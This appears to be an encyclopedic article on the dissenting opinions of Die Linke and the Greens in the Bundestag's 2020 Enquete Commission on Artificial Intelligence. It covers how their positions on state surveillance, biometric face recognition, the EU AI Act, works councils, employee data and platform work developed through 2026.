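# Die Linke and Green dissenting opinions in the Bundestag's Enquete Commission on Artificial Intelligence (2020)

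## What was the commission, and how did its members record dissent?

The Enquete Commission on Artificial Intelligence was a temporary body of the Bundestag, the German federal parliament, which studied AI and its effects on society from 2018 to 2020. It had 19 members of parliament and 19 outside experts. Their report, Drucksache 19/23700, came out on 28 October 2020 and runs to about 800 pages. Members who disagreed with what the majority had adopted could add a dissenting opinion (*Sondervotum*), and the report contains 71 of these. The dissenters included the members for Die Linke, a socialist party, and for Bündnis 90/Die Grünen, the Greens. Both parties were in opposition, as were the liberal FDP and the far-right AfD. The conservative CDU/CSU and the Social Democrats (SPD) governed.

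### Mandate and powers

The Bundestag sets up an Enquete Commission by resolution when a question is too broad for one of its standing committees. It did so for AI on 28 June 2018. The SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist was wir daraus machen* (2018) lists CDU/CSU, SPD, FDP and Die Linke as sponsors, but not the Greens or the AfD. The commission first met on 27 September 2018, according to the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Bundestag setzt Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz ein* (2018). Its mandate was to develop concrete proposals for political decision-makers and to identify where the state needed to act in Germany, in Europe and internationally.

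Half the seats in such a commission go to experts nominated by the parliamentary groups (*Fraktionen*, the members of one party or of allied parties). When the Bundestag debated the report on 5 November 2020, Nadine Schön of the CDU/CSU said that the format was especially suited to discussing political, ethical and economic aspects together, and that the groups had picked experts to cover that range (Bundestag, *Stenografischer Bericht, 189. Sitzung*, 2020). The experts were members of the commission, not witnesses before it, but because the groups nominated them, they did little to change the balance of power. The CDU/CSU nominated seven, the SPD four, and the other four groups two each.

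An Enquete Commission's recommendations bind neither the Bundestag nor the government, and the Greens worried about this well before the report was finished. After the first interim results appeared in December 2019, Anna Christmann and other Green members asked the government 25 questions about which recommendations it would carry out. They explained in the preamble that an earlier commission, on the internet and digital society, had also made recommendations, and that as far as they knew no government had ever taken them up. In its reply, *Umsetzung der Handlungsempfehlungen aus der ersten Halbzeit der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), the government responded to all 25 questions together, saying that ministers did not base their actions on provisional reports and would not comment on them in public.

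### Members and project groups

The commission split into six project groups, and each drafted one chapter. Three worked from February to September 2019, and the other three followed. The table, based on the Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), shows who chaired each group and who sat on it for Die Linke and the Greens as of 12 June 2020.

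| Project group | Chair | Die Linke (full seat; deputy) | Greens (full seat; deputy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Ronja Kemmer, CDU/CSU | Jessica Tatti; Florian Butollo | Danyal Bayaz; Dieter Janecek |
| State | Anke Domscheit-Berg, Die Linke | Anke Domscheit-Berg; Katharina Zweig | Tabea Rößner; Stefan Heumann |
| Health | Anna Christmann, Greens | Petra Sitte; Achim Kessler | Anna Christmann; Hannah Bast |
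| Work, education, research | René Röspel, SPD | Jessica Tatti; Florian Butollo | Anna Christmann; Danyal Bayaz |
| Mobility | Daniela Kluckert, FDP | Anke Domscheit-Berg; Andreas Wagner | Dieter Janecek; Hannah Bast |
| Media | Joana Cotar, AfD | Petra Sitte; Katharina Zweig | Tabea Rößner; Stefan Heumann |

Four of these people were experts. Die Linke had nominated Butollo, a sociologist of work, and Zweig, a computer scientist. The Greens' experts were Bast, also a computer scientist, and Heumann, from a technology policy think tank. Both parties gave their full seats to members of parliament and made their experts deputies, whereas CDU/CSU, SPD and FDP gave full seats to experts as well.

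A person listed as a deputy was a deputy in that project group, but not necessarily in the commission. Röspel, for instance, chaired the group on work and was a deputy in the one on the economy. The four experts were all full members of the commission, since the list contains exactly 19 experts. It contains more than 19 members of parliament, so some of them must have been deputies in the commission. Sitte was a full member and a deputy leader of Die Linke's parliamentary group, according to Hoffmann (2020) in *Nicht besonders clever*, an article in the left-wing weekly Jungle World.

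Each project group had 13 full seats: five for the CDU/CSU, three for the SPD, two for the AfD, and one each for the FDP, Die Linke and the Greens. The governing parties, CDU/CSU and SPD, could outvote everyone else when they agreed, so a member for Die Linke or the Greens had to persuade members from other parties to get a sentence into the text.

They evidently persuaded people. Domscheit-Berg led the drafting on the state and Christmann led the drafting on health, so two of the parties' members were responsible for chapters of the majority text, the analysis and recommendations that the commission adopted. Daniela Kolbe of the SPD, who chaired the commission, called the health chapter extremely consensual. Sitte told the Bundestag that the potential for conflict had been greatest in the groups on work and on the economy. Tatti held Die Linke's full seat in both groups.

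### What the report covers, and which AI it means

Schröder and Röspel (2020), who both helped write the report, give the fullest outline of it in a reader of extracts they compiled for trade unionists. Lothar Schröder was one of the SPD's experts and had sat on the national board of the services union ver.di. Chapter A of the report is a summary, and chapter B covers the mandate and working methods. Chapter C contains the substance of the report, starting with a general part (*Mantelbericht*) on questions common to all fields: data, discrimination, risk, law, ethics, society, ecological sustainability and research, with a late addition on pandemics. The six project groups' chapters follow. Christmann said that the Greens had pressed for the separate chapters on climate protection and on the coronavirus.

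In the general part, the members also wrote that no existing system came anywhere near human abilities and that scientists disagreed about how near such systems could ever come. The commission considered it very unlikely that any would do so in the short or medium term. It therefore concentrated on "weak" AI, meaning systems already in use or realistic within a few years, and above all on systems that learn from data.

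Sitte, Christmann and Bayaz, who spoke for Die Linke and the Greens in the plenary debate, did not object to this premise. Sitte called the technology epochal but thought "machine learning" was a better name for it. The premise has become harder to defend because general-purpose language models, which can write, program and answer questions across many subjects, improved very quickly after 2020.

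### How a dissenting opinion came about

Each project group drafted its own chapter of the report, while the full commission worked on the general part. Schröder and Röspel count 94 meetings of the commission and its groups. The commission then voted on the drafts. Members who had lost a vote, or who accepted a passage but wanted to go further, wrote a dissenting opinion for the final report. Other members could answer it with a reply (*Replik*), which the report also includes.

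The public saw little of the disagreement before the final report. Each project group published a short summary of its provisional results, the first three in December 2019 and those on work, mobility and media on 25 September 2020, the same date as the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Arbeit mit KI und trotz KI* (2020). These summaries gave the majority's view and left dissent to the final report. However, a footnote in the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2019) mentions an unnamed minority that wanted public funding only for AI that serves the common good.

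Sitte also complained more broadly about secrecy, telling the Bundestag that the majority had put off involving the public for at least a year and a half and had let people in only once there were results. Sitte said this must never happen again in an Enquete Commission. The Greens and Mario Brandenburg of the FDP were among those who applauded. Christmann agreed that the online consultation had come much too late, and Brandenburg too would have liked more participation.

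Schröder and Röspel count 71 dissenting opinions and 6 replies but don't divide them by party. The speeches of 5 November give a rough idea of the distribution. Stefan Sauer (CDU/CSU), the commission's deputy chair, said that the dissenting opinions took up more than 90 pages, compared with about 500 pages the members had written together, and that Die Linke and the AfD were mainly to blame. If Sauer's figure is right, the average dissenting opinion is little more than a page long, so many of them must be objections to particular passages rather than rival reports.

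Dissent was not confined to those two parties, however. All six parliamentary groups filed at least one dissenting opinion:

- CDU/CSU wanted a more permissive approach to data.
- The SPD wanted regulation graded by risk, in a text for which it thanked its expert Jan Kuhlen and the digital policy association D64.
- The FDP opposed regulating AI in advance of its use.
- The Greens asked for clear rules on how AI spreads information and disinformation on social media.
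- The AfD's Peter Felser spoke of several additional opinions.
- Die Linke wrote a large share of the 90 pages, by Sauer's account.

The two governing parties disagreed over how to regulate AI. Elvan Korkmaz-Emre of the SPD told the Bundestag that she had read "with some astonishment" dissenting opinions that would have removed two basic principles from European data protection law: that an organisation may use personal data only for a stated purpose, and that it should collect as little as possible. The members who made up "the majority" may therefore have changed from one page to the next, and the Greens or Die Linke may be on the same side as one of the governing parties in a dissenting opinion.

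The members also disagreed about what dissenting opinions were for. Brandenburg said that the FDP had used them sparingly, because it made no sense to spend two years looking for a compromise and then write a treatise on how one would have done everything better. Sauer thought that the length of the dissenting opinions did not do justice to the effort the others had put into reaching agreement with Die Linke. Jan Korte, a member for Die Linke, called out that this was the job, and Tatti called out that nobody was obliged to agree with the CDU/CSU on everything. Korte and Tatti have the stronger argument, at least under the rules. A commission that advises parliament is more useful if readers can see where its members disagreed. Brandenburg's point still has some force, since 71 separate objections are a lot to read.

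### The final vote

Hoffmann reports that nearly all the parliamentary groups approved the final report and that only Die Linke abstained. In the Bundestag, Felser said that the AfD had in the end voted for the report, although it considered it only the lowest common denominator. Brandenburg said that the FDP supported the report, and Sauer confirmed that Die Linke had abstained.

Two remarks in the same debate make the record of the vote slightly less clear. Sauer said that the commission had "lost" both the AfD and Die Linke, which suggests that the AfD had withheld its approval. But Kluckert, of the FDP, said that the AfD backed the report, while adding that its members had not written a line in the project group on mobility. Kluckert also said that Die Linke had not taken part in the vote at all, but Sitte issued a press release to explain Die Linke's abstention, which is good evidence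 that there was one.

Die Linke would not approve the commission's report, even though it had helped to create the commission. The Greens had not been among the sponsors, but Bayaz called the report a really good foundation. Kluckert accused Die Linke of refusing a compromise that included many of the party's demands.

Sitte explained why in a press release that Hoffmann quotes. She said the report lacked proposals for a European approach to AI built on social and democratic values, and defined Europe's development "merely in competition with the USA and China". Die Linke objected to this *Standortlogik*, the habit of judging policy by whether it makes a country more attractive to business. In the Bundestag, Sitte said that Die Linke had repeatedly had to push for the common good, and that the majority had in the end followed the logic of competition because AI is a market worth billions.

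The charge is slightly too broad. Marc Jongen of the AfD read out the report's statement that AI applications should primarily serve people's well-being and dignity and benefit society. Sitte also drew a contrast with the two rivals in her own speech, associating China with total political surveillance and the United States with total economic exploitation. She mainly disagreed about what should follow from the comparison. Die Linke wanted cooperation within Europe and quick regulation of the platform market, while others wanted European companies to catch up.

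The Greens read the same report quite differently. Christmann praised its European spirit and thought it was ahead of the government's AI strategy, which she considered too national. Bayaz argued that leading in AI ethics also required leading in the application of AI. He rejected the idea that Europe stood equally far from China and the United States, and wanted to work with the Americans on AI, a position Die Linke would have been very unlikely to endorse.

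### Reception in 2020

The SPD was pleased with the report. In the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (2020), Röspel listed what his party had got into the recommendations, including more research on AI's effects on the labour market and stronger co-determination, the legal right of works councils to take part in certain company decisions. Schröder used traffic-light colours to rate the report against 21 demands that ver.di had made about AI, marking fifteen green, four yellow and two red. One of the green ones was a ban on autonomous weapons. Sitte judged the same passage much more harshly, because the commission used the word *Ächtung* (roughly "outlawing"), which Die Linke found too vague, and did not call for an immediate ban.

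Bitkom (2020), Germany's digital industry association, called the report a mammoth work and a lasting reference. Its president, Achim Berg, added that demands for separate AI regulation went in completely the wrong direction, and that a principle of making data available had to replace that of collecting as little as possible. These favourable verdicts came from people with a stake in the result. Röspel and Schröder had helped to write the report, and Susanne Dehmel, a member of Bitkom's management, had sat for the CDU/CSU in the project groups on health and on work.

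Hoffmann, who had no such stake, was less impressed. The commission had failed to agree on the SPD's proposal for an "algorithm TÜV", a software inspection body modelled on the one that tests German cars, and in Hoffmann's view none of the project groups had come up with concrete measures. That judgment is too harsh, since Brandenburg counted more than 230 proposals in the report, though many are requests to examine, promote or research something.

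## How did they differ on surveillance and the state's use of AI?

In the majority text, the commission accepted AI in public administration and policing within legal limits, and called for a worldwide ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Die Linke and the Greens have both since asked the Bundestag to rule out biometric remote identification in public spaces, which recognises people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. They differ more on other police uses of data, where Die Linke has also called for bans, while the Greens have accepted some new powers and asked for legal conditions.

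### What the majority recommended

The project group on the state divided its work among three working groups: one on public administration, one on smart cities and open data, and one on internal security, defence and IT security. According to the report's executive summary (Bundestag, 2020), the members wanted AI to make it easier for citizens to submit applications and for officials to process them. They imagined a free service available round the clock in several languages.

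They also wanted the state to check its systems for discrimination. Where equal treatment is especially important, as in access to social benefits, authorities should regularly examine both the machine's result and the official's final decision. Checking both makes sense because an official may correct a biased recommendation or add a new bias. People affected by a decision based on AI should receive enough information to exercise their rights and, if necessary, question the decision.

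The summary's only recommendation on policing is that authorities should consider costs and benefits, check that a measure is proportionate, and weigh the fundamental rights of the people affected. This adds little to the law, since the German constitution already requires the state to act proportionately. The recommendation doesn't rule out face recognition, software that predicts crime, or any other technique.

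The members could not agree on whether to sort AI systems into risk classes in advance, as the Data Ethics Commission, a government advisory body, had proposed. They did agree that binding requirements should apply only to high-risk applications. In the extracts that Schröder and Röspel compiled, the members warned against placing AI under general suspicion and wanted transparency requirements to depend on how critical a system was in its particular use.

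### Decisions that courts must be able to review

The strictest limit on the state's use of AI is in the law chapter of the report's general part. The commission started from Article 19(4) of the constitution, which lets people challenge acts of the state in court. Many laws give officials discretion, for instance where an authority "may" grant a permit. A court can review how officials used that discretion only if it knows their main reasons.

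The commission concluded that authorities may use AI for discretionary decisions only if the system reveals the considerations behind each one. Classical expert systems, which follow fixed rules, could do this, but neural networks and other learning systems could not, at least in 2020. The commission therefore ruled out learning systems for these decisions for as long as outsiders could not follow their reasoning. Today's language models can write a justification for almost any decision, but it need not reflect how the model reached its result, so they don't clearly meet the requirement either.

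Full automation of a decision remained possible only where a statute expressly provided for it and left the authority no discretion. For example, if the law requires an authority to pay a benefit to everyone who meets certain conditions, a machine can in principle check the conditions and issue the decision. The commission listed provisions on fully automated decisions in tax law, social law and general administrative law.

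Schröder and Röspel also include the commission's reasoning on a harder case, software that merely advises an official. No statute covered such software. The commission thought the need for one depended on how typically officials followed the software's recommendation, because the more they did, the more the recommendation itself would burden the person affected. It therefore recommended research on how often officials contradict AI. This test is sensible, but it leaves the legal question open until someone has done the research, and authorities can keep using the software in the meantime.

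Die Linke later complained that the government had ignored this part of the report. In a 2023 Bundestag motion on the draft EU AI Act, the party cited the government's answers to its questions in two successive years. The party said these showed that ministries and agencies already used AI extensively without applying the commission's recommendations for the public sector. A committee reported on the motion in the Bundestag's *Künstliche Intelligenz nachhaltig und sozial gerecht regulieren* (2023). The complaint is broad, and outsiders would find it difficult to check for each system, which is one of the better arguments for a public register of the AI that authorities use.

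The EU's AI Act has since classed systems that help decide on public benefits or asylum applications as high-risk, which means they require documentation and human oversight. The commission had failed to agree on risk classes of this kind. Die Linke still argued that the federal administration should be especially critical when using AI in a general motion on the technology's risks, *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen* (Lemke, Bünger et al., 2026).

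### Autonomous weapons and the record of dissent

The commission recommended that the government continue to work for a worldwide ban on lethal autonomous weapons, in a way that allowed as many states as possible to take part. The English summary uses "ban" for *Ächtung*, the word that Sitte had criticised.

The two sides also disagreed about timing. Waiting for many states to agree on a treaty improves the chance of including the large military powers, but it also lets those powers delay the treaty. A smaller group of states could ban the weapons at once, though probably without the countries most likely to build them. The AI Act did not resolve the disagreement, because it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

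Neither Die Linke nor the Greens filed a dissenting opinion on the summary's chapter on regulation and government, which contains the recommendations on policing and weapons. The summary's footnotes list two dissenting opinions from the CDU/CSU, on data and on people and society, and one from Die Linke, on business and work, signed by Sitte, Tatti and Butollo. Members could also dissent from the full chapters on which the summary was based, so some may have disagreed with the chapter on the state even though the footnotes list no dissent from it.

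The two parties made their demands on face recognition most fully in motions from 2024 onwards. These responded to laws and bills that did not exist in 2020, and a motion sets out the position of a parliamentary group, not of its members on a commission. The motions therefore show how the dispute developed, but they are not evidence of what any dissenting opinion contained.

### Face recognition and the AI Act

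Die Linke was already questioning the government about face recognition when the commission began its work. The Federal Police had tested the technology at Berlin's Südkreuz railway station from August 2017 to July 2018. Ulla Jelpke and other Die Linke members asked about the results, and the government (Bundesregierung) replied in *Ergebnisse des Pilotprojekts zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin Südkreuz* (2018), two months after the commission's first meeting.

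The Greens had a chance to act on the issue when they entered government with the SPD and the FDP in 2021. In their coalition agreement, the three parties rejected the use of biometrics for surveillance and promised to rule out biometric recognition in public spaces through European law. The civil-liberties association Humanistische Union quoted both commitments in *Offener Brief Menschenrechte schützen biometrische Fernidentifizierung verbieten*, a March 2024 open letter to the Bundestag. By then it was clear that the AI Act would contain only a limited ban.

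The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its bans have applied since February 2025. It prohibits live biometric remote identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement, with three exceptions:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack;
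- finding people suspected of certain serious crimes.

Even in these cases, a member state must first pass a law that permits the use. A court or an independent authority must also approve the use, although in an emergency the police may start first and request approval within 24 hours. The Act treats searching recordings afterwards as high-risk rather than banning it, and generally requires approval and a link to a crime, the threat of a crime or a missing person.

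The AI Act lets member states adopt stricter rules, so the dispute returned to the Bundestag. On 20 March 2024, a week after the European Parliament approved the Act, Domscheit-Berg, Sitte and colleagues (2024) asked the Bundestag to ban biometric face recognition in public spaces in their motion *Anonymität erhalten*. They considered a legal basis for AI urgently necessary but thought the Act did not go far enough. Domscheit-Berg and Sitte were both former members of the commission. The Humanistische Union argued the same month that Germany needed a national ban because the coalition had not obtained a complete European one.

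After an attacker killed three people and injured eight on 23 August 2024, the coalition of the SPD, the Greens and the FDP responded that autumn with two security bills. *Persönliche Erklärung nach §31 GO BT* (2024), a statement on the bills that the Green member Ulle Schauws put on her website, opens with the attack. The bills included new powers for the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA), the Federal Police and the migration office, among them biometric searches for suspects in the most serious crimes.

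Beate Müller-Gemmeke, another Green member, called the new powers highly problematic for civil rights in her *Persönliche Erklärung* (2024), but said she would vote for the counter-terrorism bill against her personal conviction. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, refused to consent to the bill on the same day.

The Greens had accepted biometric searches by the police, which makes it harder to present the two parties as having always held the same position. Accepting these searches did not strictly break the Greens' promise on public spaces, because comparing a suspect's picture with other pictures is different from scanning everyone who walks through a station.

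### The motions, bills and votes of 2025 and 2026

The Greens returned to opposition in 2025 and took a stricter position. In *Vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz ermöglichen*, Lenhard, von Notz and colleagues (2025) asked for a law banning biometric identification in public spaces, both live and from recordings, and pointed out that the AI Act allowed such a ban. In the same motion, dated 21 October 2025, they also praised the Act as a pioneering legal framework and urged the government to implement it faster and promote innovation.

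Die Linke submitted a motion on the subject on 17 March 2026. According to the text published by the Bundestag, the party objected that the government's bill to implement the AI Act did nothing to restrict remote biometric identification. The Interior Ministry had meanwhile drafted extensive new powers to use it. Die Linke also accused the responsible supervisory authorities of seriously failing to enforce existing EU law. In the Bundestag's *Für öffentliche Räume ohne automatisierte biometrische Erkennungssysteme* (2026), a committee summarised the party's argument that the Act left gaps that were incompatible with civil liberties and human dignity and that prepared the way for more mass surveillance.

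The two parties wanted much the same rule for public spaces but disagreed about the related European law. The Greens saw it as a good law that a national ban would complete, while Die Linke focused more on what it permits.

The committee reported on the Green motion on the same day, 10 June 2026, in the Bundestag's *Vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz ermöglichen* (2026). heise online's *Bundestag passes AI law* reported that the Bundestag then passed the implementing law with the votes of the CDU/CSU and the SPD, which had governed together since 2025. Die Linke, the Greens and the AfD voted against it. Opposition motions to ban biometric remote identification in public spaces and to introduce a compulsory transparency register failed.

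The new law made the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecommunications and energy, the main supervisor of AI, except where a specialised authority is responsible. That exception resembles the commission's advice to rely on authorities that already know their sector. Data protection authorities had wanted to supervise particularly sensitive systems themselves. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch complained, according to heise online, that authorities still have no duty to register the AI they use.

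The defeat of a national ban did not by itself permit live face recognition, because the AI Act requires a separate law to allow it. The government's next proposals concerned other techniques. The left-wing daily junge Welt, citing the news agency dpa, reported that ministers had agreed on three bills to give the BKA and the Federal Police more digital powers. The bills would let the police automatically search large amounts of data and detect patterns in them, which the government considered necessary for complex investigations, such as those into terrorism.

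The bills would also allow the police to compare faces with pictures on the internet. Humanistische Union's *Gemeinsame Stellungnahme zu den Gesetzentwürfen zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit*, a joint statement with other groups, argued that such a search affects everyone whose picture is online, including people in the background of someone else's photograph. On this view, a search interferes with people's rights even when it finds no match, because the system has processed their faces. This is a strong objection to searching the whole internet, but a weaker one to comparing a suspect's picture with a limited police database.

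Die Linke responded on 7 July 2026 with another motion in the Bundestag. It demanded bans on using automated face recognition to identify people in public spaces and on building, merging or using data collections that would make comprehensive biometric surveillance possible. Both bans would apply to private companies as well as the state, whereas the AI Act's ban on live identification covers only law enforcement. Die Linke argued that public safety could not justify tools that place the whole population under general suspicion.

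In a motion the same month, the Greens sought to make police data systems lawful rather than abolish them. The motion dealt with Polizei 20/20, a programme to bring the information systems of all 20 German police authorities into a common "data house". The Greens thought the programme could become a model if its designers built in data protection and IT security from the start and the police worked with the federal data protection commissioner. They also wanted decisions to be traceable, a condition similar to the commission's finding on judicial review.

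The Greens' approach fits the case law fairly well. In 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court found the rules on automated police data analysis in Hesse and Hamburg unconstitutional, but it allowed such analysis under conditions that become stricter the more deeply the analysis intrudes into people's lives. Die Linke would answer that a technique can satisfy a court and still be bad policy, especially if later governments relax the conditions.

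### An example: live face recognition at a railway station

If a city wanted cameras at its main railway station to recognise wanted people walking past, it could not simply install them for its own use, because the Federal Police is responsible for security at German railway stations. The city would have to persuade the Federal Police, which would need a legal basis.

Under the majority text, the answer would depend on proportionality. If 100,000 people pass through the station each day, five of them are wanted, and the system recognises four of those five but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other passengers, it would produce four correct alarms and about 100 false ones a day. Permanent scanning for every outstanding arrest warrant would be hard to justify on these figures. Scanning for a few hours, after a specific threat and for a handful of suspects, would be easier to defend, and the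 majority's recommendation on policing does not exclude it.

The commission's legal finding would also limit what officers could do after an alarm. An officer would have to decide whether to stop the passenger, and would need reasons a court could examine. If officers stopped almost everyone the system flagged, the alarm itself would begin to look like the decision, and by the commission's reasoning it might need its own statutory basis.

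The AI Act would permit the short operation if it fell under one of the three exceptions, a German law provided for it, and a court or independent authority approved it. It would not permit permanent scanning for ordinary warrants. Die Linke's motion of July 2026 and the Greens' motion of October 2025 would forbid both, and Die Linke's motion would also forbid a private company from identifying passengers this way.

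The two parties would be more likely to disagree over letting police use a photograph of a suspect in a serious crime to search for the same face online. Die Linke's proposed ban on large biometric collections would rule out the kind of database this search normally needs. In 2024, the Greens supported a biometric search power for the most serious crimes, though some did so reluctantly.

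## How did they differ on work?

Of the two parties, only Die Linke dissented from the executive summary's chapter on business and work, in the opinion signed by Sitte, Tatti and Butollo. The majority text on work adopted most of what trade unions wanted, particularly on works councils' rights, but was much vaguer about platform workers, employee data and who should benefit from the money AI saves.

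### How much room the majority left for dissent

Schröder's rating of the report against ver.di's 21 demands gives a rough idea of what a member to the left of the majority could still want. In his reader with Röspel, he marked 15 demands green. The four he marked yellow, for partly met, are a fair distribution of work, social insurance for platform workers, a legal right to lifelong training and a separate law on employee data. The two he marked red are state-supported part-time work for training and protection of whistleblowers.

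Schröder's ratings are one member's opinion, and he evidently gave a green mark when he thought the commission shared an aim, whether or not its recommendations would achieve it. He gave one to the demand that AI must create more jobs than it destroys, which no commission can guarantee. He gave another to the demand that machines must never give people orders, although the majority text mentions retail logistics companies whose software already directs the work.

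The six demands without a green mark are therefore the minimum that a left-wing member could have objected to, but they are not evidence that Sitte, Tatti and Butollo raised all six.

The red mark for whistleblowers is a little odd, because the commission expected employees to report breaches of the law when it listed who should do what to regulate AI at work. In Schröder's view, it still did not take up the demand to protect them. A 2023 German law has since filled most of this gap by protecting employees who report crimes and many other breaches. A 2019 EU directive already required such a law, so the omission probably made little difference.

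### Jobs and the gains from AI

Only 6 percent of German companies used AI in 2020, and another 22 percent were testing it or planning to, according to the Bundestag's summary of the project group's provisional results. By 2024, about 20 percent of companies with at least ten employees used it, according to the Federal Statistical Office.

Because AI had so few users, the group had little evidence about its effect on jobs. In earlier waves of automation, new jobs had always outnumbered the ones that disappeared. The members doubted that this would happen with AI, since it might affect cognitive work, which had been relatively hard to automate. They mentioned call centres, lorry drivers, and the clerks who assess customers at banks and insurers. They also thought that sudden job losses in some occupations might coincide with a shortage of skilled workers in others.

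The group recommended more research and asked associations, unions and research institutes to help monitor each industry. That was sensible in 2020, but it didn't commit anyone to act on the results. The members' doubts have held up better than the historical comparison, because language models now do a great deal of cognitive work.

The members went further in their vision of 2030, in which most employees covered by collective agreements would have several extra days off a year, which people would call the "AI dividend". Some of the productivity gains from AI would go into social insurance, so it would no longer depend on wages alone. The members added that they had disagreed about a value-added levy, one way of paying for this.

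German employers pay social insurance contributions on wages. A company that pays a fifth of its €5 million payroll in contributions owes €1 million. If software replaces workers who earn a fifth of that payroll, the company owes only €800,000, even if it produces as much as before. With a levy on value added instead, it would still owe €1 million as long as its value added stayed the same.

Supporters can argue that the levy protects pensions and health insurance when machines replace workers. Opponents can answer that it also penalises companies that invest heavily without cutting jobs. Both points are correct, so the choice depends largely on how many jobs one expects AI to replace, which the group had said it didn't know. The majority text does not name the members on either side. The levy is an old demand on the German left, so Die Linke's dissent probably, but not certainly, addresses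 it.

The group said it had lacked the time to examine social insurance properly and proposed an expert commission for the next parliament. Germany has not introduced a value-added levy since then, and unions would still have to negotiate the AI dividend.

### The rights of works councils

German employers already needed the works council's agreement to introduce equipment that monitors employees' behaviour or performance, and the courts applied this rule to any equipment capable of doing so. The project group thought this law suited machines that stay the same for years. A learning system can change after the works council has agreed to it, so the group wanted co-determination to continue for as long as the company uses the system.

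They also had evidence that works councils were often left out. In a 2019 ver.di survey, only 9 percent of employee representatives said their company fully involved them in planning AI, and 23 percent said it partly did. Eighty-eight percent wanted more and stronger rights in planning. A German works council member from Amazon told the group how hard it was for a local body to influence systems designed by a global company.

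The SPD parliamentary group named co-determination, along with transparency and training, as its main instruments for AI at work. This gave Die Linke an ally on co-determination inside the government. But the SPD governed with the CDU/CSU, and the majority text lists co-determination both as one of Germany's strengths, because it can build trust in AI, and as a risk, because it can delay innovation.

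The recommendations were nevertheless quite specific. The Works Council Modernisation Act, which the Bundestag passed in 2021, put some of them into law.

| What the majority wanted for works councils | The law since 2021 |
|---|---|
| Easy access to outside experts, paid for by the employer or the state | Largely met. If a works council has to assess AI, the law treats an expert as necessary, and the employer pays. |
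| Meetings by video | Met, under certain conditions. |
| A right to initiate and decide on training jointly with the employer | Partly met. Either side can call in a conciliation board, but the board cannot impose a solution. |
| A say from the moment the company defines a system's purpose | Partly met. The employer must inform and consult the works council about planned AI, but does not need its consent. |
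| Influence on the amount and intensity of work that AI creates | Open, apart from older rights on health protection. |
| Co-determination even if a system uses no personal data | Open. The main right over technology still depends on whether it can monitor employees. |

The Act also made clear that works councils keep their say over guidelines for selecting staff if AI helps to write them.

A court case shows why the last row of the table matters. An employer let its staff use ChatGPT for work through their private accounts, and the works council applied to stop this. The Hamburg labour court rejected the application in January 2024 because the employer could not monitor what employees did in those accounts. The works council therefore had no veto over a tool that might change everyone's job. It would have had a much better case if the commission's recommendation had become law.

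Employers can reasonably object to such a broad right, because a company could hardly install an update if its works council had to approve every change to every AI system. As a practical answer, the majority suggested that the employer and works council first sign a framework agreement on matters such as data protection and transparency, then negotiate only what is particular to each system.

### Monitoring, hiring and employee data

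The majority text presents mixed evidence on whether AI makes work harder. In a 2016 survey by the German Trade Union Confederation (DGB), 55 percent of respondents said that digitalisation had increased their workload. Works councils surveyed by a union-affiliated institute, however, mainly blamed understaffing, poor management, more orders and bad organisation. The members accepted both findings. They concluded that systems designed only to monitor people and speed up their work contradict social partnership, the cooperation of employers and unions, but they did not ask for a ban on such systems.

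They were stricter about hiring and personnel management. They wanted humans to continue making personnel decisions, and companies to tell people in advance which data a system uses, for what purpose and by what logic. They also said employers should not collect data that people cannot deliberately control, which seems to rule out judging applicants by involuntary facial expressions. Their position was probably popular, since only 6 percent of working people in one survey would let a computer preselect job applicants on its own, compared with 53 percent who would let it check spelling.

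The EU's AI Act has since turned part of this into law. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that infer employees' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. It classifies AI for hiring, promotion, dismissal and performance evaluation as high-risk, and employers must inform workers and their representatives before using such a system. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

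The Act regulates most monitoring of performance without forbidding it, so employers can still collect very detailed data. In October 2020, the month the commission's report came out, the data protection authority of Lower Saxony ordered Amazon to stop continuously recording the minute-by-minute performance of workers at its warehouse in Winsen. An administrative court in Hanover overturned the order in 2023, accepting that Amazon needed the data to run the warehouse.

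A separate law on employee data could settle such cases. Germany's data protection commissioners have wanted one since 1984, according to the majority text. In the work chapter, the members nevertheless recommended good examples, technical standards and an index for comparing companies. In the health chapter, whose drafting Christmann led, they went further and said Germany needed up-to-date data protection for employees. Schröder's yellow mark seems about right.

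The Greens later had a chance to pass such a law while in government. The need for one grew in 2023, when the European Court of Justice objected to a rule in the state of Hesse that closely resembled the main federal provision on employee data. The labour and interior ministries finished a draft in October 2024, but the coalition collapsed the following month and the draft lapsed.

### Platform workers

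Platform workers find jobs, such as delivering food, through an app or website. Many are formally self-employed, so they usually lack paid holidays, protection against dismissal and employer pension contributions. ver.di wanted platform operators to pay into social insurance. The majority recommended only examining, on the basis of research, whether suitable criteria and rules could be created for classifying vulnerable platform workers. This is one of the weakest recommendations in the chapter, and it gave members who wanted platforms to pay a reason to dissent.

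The courts acted faster than the commission had proposed. On 1 December 2020, about a month after the report appeared, the Federal Labour Court ruled that a man who had checked product displays in shops and petrol stations through an app was an employee. He could turn down any single job, but the app rewarded people who accepted many and gave exact instructions for each, so in practice he could not organise the work freely. The ruling helps people in similar positions, but each of them still has to go to court.

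The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 makes this easier. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls a worker, the law presumes that the worker is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to transpose it. They may decide whether the presumption also applies in social insurance proceedings, so the directive does not guarantee what ver.di had asked for. Germany abstained when EU ministers approved the directive in March 2024 because the FDP, then in government with the Greens, opposed it.

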